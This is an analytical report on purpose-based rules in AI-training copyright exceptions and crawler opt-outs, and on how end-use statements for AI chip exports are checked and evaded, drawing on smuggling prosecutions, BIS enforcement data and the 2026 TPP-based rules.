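These conclusions are reasonable on the evidence, but Kneschke had the burden of proof while LAION held most of the documents. A photographer who finds a chat message online cannot see LAION's accounts or the terms on which a company lent it computers.

A company could also pass the test by paying for an entire dataset and downloading it when it becomes public. It would have no preferential access, because everyone else could download the data at the same time, however much influence its money had bought. Open publication satisfies the test even when one company is by far the best equipped to use the data.

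### The charge of data laundering

In *AI Data Laundering*, the technology writer Andy Baio (2022) argued that companies leave universities and non-profits to collect copyrighted material, then train on it while avoiding responsibility for the collection. The article popularised the term "data laundering" for this practice.

One of his examples was Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had trained partly on WebVid-10M. University of Oxford researchers had taken that dataset's 10.7 million clips from the stock agency Shutterstock, relying on the UK's copyright exception for non-commercial research. Meta presented Make-A-Video as research too, but the company could use what it learned in commercial products.

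Baio's other main example was LAION. He reported that Stability AI had paid for much of the computing power used to create LAION's datasets. Stability AI then used the datasets for Stable Diffusion and raised $101 million from investors in October 2022. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* notes that a LAION co-founder worked at Stability AI by the time of the lawsuit. This shows that the two organisations were close and that Stability AI benefited, but not that it told LAION what to build. The co-founder's job in 2024 is weak evidence that Stability AI influenced LAION in 2021.

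Common Crawl is a much larger source of training data than LAION. Its founders wanted to give small companies and researchers the kind of web archive that only search engines had. In the Mozilla Foundation report *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) examined 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64% were trained on Common Crawl data. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, came from the archive.

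In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archive included many articles from behind newspapers' paywalls. Some news sites send the full text to every visitor and then hide it with a program that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run that program, so it captures the full text. Reisner also found that articles remained in the archive after Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing them. Common Crawl denied misleading publishers and said that its crawler does not log in to websites or get around paywalls. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, after years in which almost all its funding had come from its founder's family foundation.

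Common Crawl started long before it received the donations, so they cannot explain why it started, but they may have made it less willing to change. Its legal position differs from LAION's because it operates in the United States and relies on fair use, which does not require it to be a research organisation.

Defenders of open datasets answer that science needs them. Few universities could afford to collect billions of pictures, so without LAION most researchers would have had to study image generators from outside. Openness also lets outsiders find problems, which they couldn't do with a company's private collection. Kneschke found his photographs in the dataset through a website that lets people search it. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University identified more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse among the dataset's links, and LAION withdrew it until it had removed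 those links.

Baio's accusation is right about who gained most, but his comparison with money laundering is partly misleading. Laundered money looks legal to whoever receives it, whereas a company that downloads pictures from LAION's links still needs its own permission or copyright exception. The research body mainly saves the company the cost of finding and sorting the material, and possibly some bad publicity. The accusation is stronger when the company receives a finished model, or when rightsholders cannot afford to sue the company that made the later copies.

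### Britain, Japan and the United States

The UK exception that the Oxford researchers relied on dates from 2014 and is narrower than Article 3. It permits copying for computational analysis only if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Anyone who then transfers the copy or uses it for another purpose infringes copyright unless the rightsholder agrees. But this ban does not cover a list of links, because the list contains no copies.

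Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed companies and universities alike to use a work if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. A company can usually train a model on novels under this exception because the software extracts statistical patterns from the text. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

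Purpose still matters under the Japanese rule. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in 2024 guidance that the exception does not cover training a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. That aim is easier to investigate than whether a purpose is scientific or commercial, because a court can examine the model's output and the developer's choice of works.

American courts decide fair use case by case. They weigh the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial, along with the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. A research purpose helps the defendant but does not guarantee a win, and a defendant with a commercial purpose can still win. In June 2025, two California judges ruled that AI companies' use of books for training was fair, although one warned that such copying would often be illegal.

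The other judge, William Alsup, did not extend this to the library of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept. Anthropic argued that it had collected them for training, but Alsup treated building the library as a separate use that this purpose could not excuse. The Hamburg judges had also looked at each step separately, though in that case the approach protected LAION. Anthropic later settled the authors' claims for $1.5 billion.

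On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used the legal database Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*The Rio Times*, 2026) reports that the court rejected the fair use defence but distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The ruling therefore leaves open whether companies can train chatbots on copyrighted works without permission.

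### Web crawlers that announce a purpose

Website owners often have to rely on a company's declared purpose when deciding whether to let it copy their work. Companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit pages and download their contents. Each request includes a name that identifies the crawler. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to find pages for its search results and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages needed to answer users' questions. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list which names may visit.

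A newspaper can therefore admit a crawler that brings it visitors from AI search and exclude one that collects training data. Pesch cites *Der Spiegel*, whose file excludes GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* also tags its pages to reserve its TDM rights. Following the Hamburg appeal judgment, Freshfields recommends that rightsholders who want a reliable opt-out use machine-readable formats such as robots.txt.

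A crawler can ignore robots.txt, but the company running it may then lose the protection of Article 4. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. But the site's owner first has to notice the violation, and any program can identify itself by any name. Some companies publish the network addresses their crawlers use, which lets a site detect impostors but doesn't reveal the purpose of a crawler's visit.

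The best-documented complaint came in August 2025 from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and delivers their pages. To test the AI search engine Perplexity, its engineers set up new websites that no search engine had listed and disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt. Cloudflare reported that Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites. It attributed the visits to an undeclared crawler that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped.

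Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling. According to its documentation, the program that makes these requests generally ignores robots.txt. The "user request" label works like a purpose-based exemption that the company has granted itself, since a site cannot easily check whether a person asked a question or whether the company kept the page afterwards.

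A label can also be accurate but cover less than a site's owner expects. Google lets publishers refuse AI training through a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended. At a US antitrust hearing in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed that Google's search division could still train its AI search features on pages from publishers who had opted out this way. Publishers could keep their pages out of that training only by withdrawing from Google Search. Many would have taken "AI training" to include training for those search features.

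Blocking every AI company's crawler may not be enough either. If a site still admits CCBot, the crawler for Common Crawl's archive, any developer can download the site's pages from that archive without visiting the site.

There is little public evidence that companies collect pages under a search label and then secretly train general models on them. Companies may be honouring their labels, or outsiders may be unable to detect violations, since it is hard to prove technically what a model was trained on. A site's logs show that a search crawler took an article on a certain day, but only the company knows whether it later added the article to a training set.

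## How are end-use statements for AI chips checked, and how have the checks been beaten?

A chip supplier can ask questions before shipping, and an official can visit the buyer afterwards, whereas a website's owner mostly has to take a crawler's stated purpose on trust.

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 1,000 AI servers from an American manufacturer. The buyer signs an end-use statement covering who will use the servers, where, and for what. An inspector can check the user and the location by visiting, but checking what the servers are used for is much harder.

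| Step | Who checks | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The supplier's sales and compliance staff | Whether the buyer exists, has a suitable building and pays with its own money |
| Licence application, if the sale needs one | BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy departments | Whether the declared user and use are acceptable, and whether government files contradict them |
| Pre-licence check | A US official who visits the buyer | Whether the business and its premises look real |
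| Post-shipment verification | A US official who visits the site | Whether the servers are there that day |

For years, many chip sales skipped the two middle steps. The licence rules targeted China, certain other countries and companies headquartered in them, so a Malaysian, Singaporean or Thai buyer usually didn't need a licence. In those cases, only the supplier examined the statement before the servers shipped. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for sales to those three countries unless the buyer or its parent company is American.

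BIS normally tells the foreign government or the company before an officer makes the final visit, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The officer also has no right to force entry to a building in another country. If the officer can't complete the check, BIS can put the buyer on its public Unverified List. Suppliers must then get another signed statement from that buyer before making any sale that doesn't need a licence.

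### When a supplier "knows"

A supplier that ships controlled chips directly to China without a licence breaks the rules regardless of what it knew. If it ships them to Malaysia and the buyer sends them on to China, the supplier's liability usually depends on what it knew.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. An authority can infer this awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a sales manager who suspects that servers will end up in Shenzhen can't protect the company by not asking.

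BIS publishes lists of warning signs, or "red flags". In May 2025 it added one for data centres that cannot show they have enough power and cooling for the chips they order. A thousand servers that draw 10 kilowatts each need 10 megawatts, so an order that large from a company with an ordinary warehouse should worry the supplier. A supplier that cannot explain a red flag should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

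Suppliers have traditionally had no general duty to verify what a buyer tells them unless there are red flags, although the November rule requires them to investigate more. The checks therefore depend heavily on the supplier's willingness to notice problems, and the supplier only gets paid if the sale goes ahead.

### How many visits BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 1,786 of them after shipment and 54 before a licence decision. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 565 applications.

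Officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, when its head asked Congress to fund a total of 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). With 12 officers, that is about 135 checks each, or between two and three a week.

The 1,840 checks covered every kind of product that BIS controls. The annual report doesn't count chips separately, so outsiders can't work out what share of exported AI chips officials have ever seen. BIS's budget is small relative to the chip trade it oversees. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the bureau's fiscal 2026 budget at $235 million. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that a single Singaporean company imported AI chips worth more than three times that amount in one month.

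Chips are in one way easier to check than most goods, because buyers order them in huge quantities and put them in a few large buildings. One visit can cover thousands of chips, and a few dozen officers could probably visit most of the biggest sites every year. BIS has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which would pay for 40 more officers abroad and 290 more enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

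Adding officers would help less if BIS sent them to the wrong places. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined the checks BIS made in fiscal 2022 and 2023 to stop goods from reaching Russia and Belarus. Most of the specialists who chose the targets did not know about or use the bureau's targeting guide, and they searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. The main case system was missing supporting records for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors studied closely.

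Follow-up was also slow. When an officer could not verify a buyer, staff were supposed to add the buyer to an internal watch list within days. In 23 of 94 such cases they took more than a year, and in another 15 they never added the buyer. These cases were not about AI chips, but BIS uses the same process for chips.

The auditors also complained that BIS checks less than 1% of the items the United States exports. BIS replied that this figure is misleading because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, pose little risk. It added that nearly 20% of the Russia-related checks had ended without a favourable rating, and took this as evidence that the checks work.

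BIS is right about the 1%. Its own figure is not very reassuring either, because an officer fooled by a staged warehouse will record the visit as favourable. BIS also rejected the auditors' proposal to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would encourage officers to rush.

### How the arms trade does it

The State Department has a similar programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern. *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* explains that Blue Lantern officials check before granting a licence, between the licence and the shipment, and after delivery. BIS, by contrast, made 97% of its checks after shipment, when a bad result can lead to a penalty but may come too late to keep the goods from the wrong user.

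Slightly under a third of the Blue Lantern cases that closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable. Officials pick suspicious cases to check, so this rate does not show what share of all exported weapons are diverted, and it cannot be compared directly with the 20% at BIS.

Weapons inspectors have some advantages that BIS would lack even with more money. Weapons buyers are often governments that want spare parts and future deliveries, whereas a trading company set up to buy chips can disappear after one sale. When the US government directly sells certain sensitive weapons, such as shoulder-fired missiles, the foreign army must also account for each one by serial number every year. BIS could demand the same for AI servers, but a count would not show what the servers were computing.

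### The Thai certificates

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* gives the government's account of the allegations.

In October 2023 one of the men ordered 750 servers from a California company for about $170 million, supposedly on behalf of a Thai business. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China. Six hundred of them contained chips that would have needed a licence for export to China. In January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million as part payment.

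That month he also asked the supplier to include two associates in an email discussion of its compliance review. The supplier pointed out that one associate's company was based in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February the chip maker itself tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through.

Two months later, the same man asked the same supplier for 500 more servers and signed an end-user certification for a different Thai company. That sale also failed, but the Justice Department did not explain why in its announcement.

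If the allegations are true, the certificates were false about both the user and the location. The check on the first order worked because the chip maker looked for evidence that did not come from the buyer, and did so before shipment. It also helped that the men were careless. When one of them said the supplier wanted more details about the buyer's company, the man who placed the orders allegedly answered, "I fake these weeks ago." A front company with a real office in Bangkok and someone to answer the phone would have been harder to catch.

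The failed attempt also seems to have had few consequences for the buyer initially. He was able to return under a new company name in the spring, and prosecutors did not file their complaints until almost two years later.

### The dummy servers

A much larger case shows what can happen when a supplier and an inspector check only after delivery. In an indictment unsealed in March 2026, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of conspiring to send servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* states that these are allegations and that the defendants are presumed innocent.

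Between 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers. Its executives and the defendants allegedly prepared false documents that named the company as the end user. A logistics firm then repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer's stock that August. Prosecutors say that the real servers were already gone, and that the defendants had staged thousands of "dummies", or non-working copies, where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. The defendants allegedly relabelled some of these dummies for a later inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for that inspection, but the announcement does not give its result.

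On this account, the declared user and location were both false. Counting boxes and labels was a weak check because someone who can copy a server's casing can also copy its label. Inspectors could have made the deception much harder by choosing servers at random, switching them on and reading the identity numbers stored in the chips. They could also have asked why so many servers were in a warehouse. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a company that has spent $2.5 billion on them normally wants them running.

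Two of the three defendants worked for the supplier. The rules on red flags rely on a selling company's staff to report what they notice, but prosecutors say senior people at this supplier helped deceive their own compliance colleagues. Even a perfect audit in August would have come about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had left.

Other smugglers may have avoided foreign inspections by presenting their purchases as domestic, since a supplier that believes it is making a domestic sale has no foreign end user to verify. In October 2025 a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they exported or tried to export. In related charges, which are still allegations in the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, prosecutors say buyers claimed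 that chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is harder to judge because no authority has publicly established that it diverted any chips. It reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

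The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) sets out the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

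Singapore had been investigating since February 2025 whether servers that companies bought and exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone somewhere else, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The disputed claim was therefore mainly about where the servers went. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that the police could not settle it from the declarations alone. They needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to, and they complain that they received little help from the United States in getting information about Super Micro.

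The ministry describes the BIS visit of 24 June 2025 as voluntary. An interview in Singapore could produce useful evidence, but not show whether the servers were still in Malaysia. In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded that they had too little evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, and they are still investigating the company.

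Nvidia did its own checks, and in November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventories had found everything where it should be. But Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg later found an error in what Nvidia had told US officials. Its count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through other hardware companies was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited also told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. As with plutonium, a stocktake cannot reliably reveal a loss if the starting count is wrong.

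Nvidia's halt to sales may not have stopped the supply either. Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, as Megaspeed imports in November 2025, five months after the halt. Nvidia says its ban on sales and shipments has been in place throughout. Both could be true if Megaspeed bought the chips from someone who already had them, but the reported import figures do not identify the seller.

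The US government's handling of the case is also disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer got involved. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

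On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will normally refuse licences for these seven. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that four other departments had wanted the listing for months.

BIS based its decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not find that any diversion had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips. Because BIS only has to show a risk, it can cut off a suspicious buyer without proving that an end-use statement was false, but an honest company can also lose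 its suppliers without proof of wrongdoing.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export controls seriously. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm works from complete sales records and shares the results with investigators, the census could resolve much of the argument about where the chips are.

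### The owner and the renter

Checking that every chip is in its declared place does not show who has been using it. Data-centre companies often rent out their machines, so a customer in Beijing can send code and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and receive a trained model without any chip crossing a border.

In that case, the Malaysian company could truthfully declare that it owned the servers and would run them in its own data centre. An inspector would find the right number of genuine servers, all switched on, and give the visit a favourable rating. The company might not have broken any law, because before November 2026 US export rules generally did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The new rule restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

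Rental contracts, payments and login records might help an inspector enforce such a restriction, but serial numbers would not. The data-centre company keeps most of these records itself, and the customer named in them may be a newly registered firm in a third country that is renting on behalf of someone else. BIS would then have to verify an end user that has never bought a chip and has no premises for an officer to visit.

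## Which measurable facts can replace a stated end use in rules on chips?

An authority can test how fast a chip is, count how many a company ships and work out roughly where each one is, without asking what anyone wants it for. BIS used such numbers in two rules it issued in 2026. The January rule set conditions for selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, and the November rule limited how much computing power data centres abroad can supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

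### How export rules measure a chip

Both rules rely on total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. AI chips can use 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which they process faster. Multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels out this difference in speed. If a chip's TPP still varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

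Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Either figure gives a TPP of about 15,832.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but is better at running chatbots, because it reads its memory faster. A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights for each piece of text it produces. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H200, which reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, can read them at most 68 times a second, compared with about 48 for an H100. The January rule therefore limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

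Measurable limits remove the incentive to lie about a chip's purpose, but they give manufacturers an incentive to design chips that stay within them, which requires no false statements. BIS's first AI chip rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's processing speed but had slower connections. The 2023 rule stopped sales of the H800, and Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of only 2,368 but more memory bandwidth than an H100.

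### The January rule for H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume it would refuse a licence to send such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips below the two limits, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is just below them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, far exceeds the TPP limit.

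| Condition | How BIS can establish it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Measurement by an independent US laboratory before export | Little, if the sample is large enough |
| Exports to China and Macau of no more than 50% of the chip's US volume, in TPP | Counting, from sales records | Whether the "US" chips stayed in the US |
| No delay to US orders and no diversion of factory capacity from US buyers | Order books and delivery times | What the factories would otherwise have made |
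| Physical security at the buyer's site | The exporter's description, or a visit | Whether it stays that way |
| A list of remote users with links to China and seven other places | Names that the buyer supplies | Whether the list is complete |
| Screening that keeps out barred remote users | The buyer's description of its procedures | Whether staff follow them |
| No military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use | The exporter's certification | Nearly everything |
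| No transfer of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | Assurances that the exporter obtains from the buyer | Whether anyone copies the files |

The laboratory test is the strongest condition. The laboratory chooses a representative sample from each shipment, so a smuggler can't just put a few permitted chips at the front. If 5% of the chips in a large shipment were too fast, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The exporter seems to choose the laboratory, so a strict laboratory has some reason to fear losing business, but BIS can disqualify a lax one at any time.

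The 50% cap is also easy to calculate, but it depends on American sales. If American customers had bought a million H200s, exporters could send 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion. And the American total includes only chips shipped "for end use in the United States", which is itself a declared end use. If a smuggler gives a false American address, the manufacturer counts the chips as domestic, and every two of them allow one more lawful export to China.

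The conditions closest to the government's concern are the hardest to check. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but not that a Chinese weapons institute will never log in to it. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, but it does not commit to a method. Still, the measurable limits reduce the damage from a false certification, because a military user who obtained chips that way would have H200s rather than B200s.

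### The November limit on rented computing power

The January conditions on remote users apply only to chips exported to China under that policy. Outside that policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated renting as beyond its export controls since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule brings remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments.

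Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides certain companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China.

For most customers, this replaces the question of purpose with the questions of how much computing power they get and who ultimately owns them. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s brings the data centre over the limit whether it uses them to design missiles or to answer customers' emails.

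One exception to the limit still depends on purpose. It covers "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that people see on social media and shopping sites. BIS considers these systems harmless to national security. But a social media company could use the same rented chips to choose videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the chips' owner and TPP would not change between the two jobs. An operator would need a way to tell the jobs apart, or would have to take the customer's word.

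The rule deals better with changes of plan. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a data centre that starts supplying such companies above the limit after it receives its chips must get a licence at that point, even if the exporter's original statement was true. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the duty applies whether or not the current owner took part in the original sale.

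### What 12 million TPP can do

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just below the limit of 12,000,000 and 758 exceed it. How much training this allows depends on the chips' peak speed. Dividing the limit by 16, the bit length most developers have traditionally used, gives a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second.

Real training runs below peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a year of training would take 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31.5 million, or about 9.5 × 10^24, operations. This is just under 10^25, the training computation above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The match may be a coincidence, and it disappears if the developer uses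 numbers with fewer bits.

| Bit length | Peak operations per second | Operations in a year at 40% | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 386 days |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 193 days |
| 4 | 3.0 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 96 days |

The last row needs newer chips, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode. It is also somewhat optimistic, since training with such short numbers is difficult and each operation on them does less work. TPP adjusts for the length of the numbers, but the AI Act's threshold counts operations without doing so.

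TPP has a different bias. Nvidia's GB300 can perform about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of them reach the limit. But each can perform only about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A customer training with 16-bit numbers would therefore get about a third less work from 200 GB300s than from 758 H100s, although the rule treats the two groups as equal.

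The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The same run would take about five months on 757 chips of that speed. A company could therefore train a model that would have been close to the best in the world two years ago without reaching the limit, although DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

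TPP measures speed, not total work. A customer could stay within the limit by renting 757 H100s for ten years and perform nearly 10^26 operations, while one that needed 800 for a weekend would exceed it. A cap on total chip-hours would track the amount of training more closely, but an authority could not check it by counting machines and would need the operator's usage records for the whole period.

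### Knowledge, ownership and splitting

Suppose a Norwegian data centre with 5,000 H100s rents 700 of them to a company in Beijing. That is about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the company later rents 100 more, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. An inspector who visited before and after the change would see the same 5,000 chips in the same racks, and could detect the change only from the operator's contracts and allocation records.

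The exporter's duty also depends on what it knows when it ships the chips, and BIS now expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. This makes it harder for them to claim ignorance, but they still rely on documents that the customer or its government supplies.

A company register is usually better evidence of ownership than any document is of purpose. But a customer can change or hide the facts a rule relies on. A Chinese company could ask a friendly investor in Singapore to set up a firm that rents chips on its behalf. If the investor really owns the firm, the register is accurate, and the connection to the Chinese company exists only in a private agreement. A start-up could also move its headquarters to Singapore while most of its engineers stay in Beijing.

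The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a stricter ownership test in September 2025, when it extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. In Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025), a lobbyist for technology firms warned that American companies could end up "chasing ownership records". That November, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the test for a year. The lobbyist's complaint has some force, since a supplier may have to trace owners through several countries. The test is also easy to avoid, because a listed company can reduce its stake to 49%.

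A customer can also split its order. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, it has about 33 million TPP in total, but no data centre is over the limit. The rule addresses the simplest version of this by counting "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and advises operators with several sites to work out whether theirs count.

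It is less clear what happens if the customer does the linking. Developers can train one model across distant sites that exchange updates only occasionally. This is more awkward than training in one building, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips and could honestly say it did not know about the others. BIS could detect the split only by comparing customer lists from different companies and countries, and the customer could use a different name at each site.

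American banking law has the same problem. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report split a large transaction into several smaller ones. Congress made this a crime, but only if the person does it "for the purpose of evading" the report. A rule against splitting activity to stay under a numerical limit can therefore still depend on purpose, although a pattern of payments just below the limit is good evidence of that purpose.

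### Checking where a chip is

Location is the fact smugglers most often lie about, and physics makes it possible to check part of it from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its unique secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel from the server to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It could be in Singapore or Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of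 the speed of light, so the chip is usually closer than this limit.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. A fast reply therefore proves the chip is near the server, while a slow one may mean only that the network is busy. Authorities would need servers close to the data centres they want to check, especially near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out a Chinese location only if the reply came in less than a millisecond.

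The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. It also can't track where a chip goes between checks, so the checks have to be frequent. But it would have exposed the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, because an empty casing has no chip to sign a response.

Nvidia introduced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that BIS audits draw on the records. The tool now covers more than 100,000 chips, which is less than six times the number of GB300s that trade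 records attribute to Megaspeed in a single month.

The mandate should make missing chips easier to notice. If an operator has bought 10,000 chips and only 8,000 report, Nvidia can ask about the rest without knowing where they went. However, the announcement covers companies that rent out chips, which may not include a trading company that buys servers to resell them. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it is checking, so BIS would do well to test the records itself.

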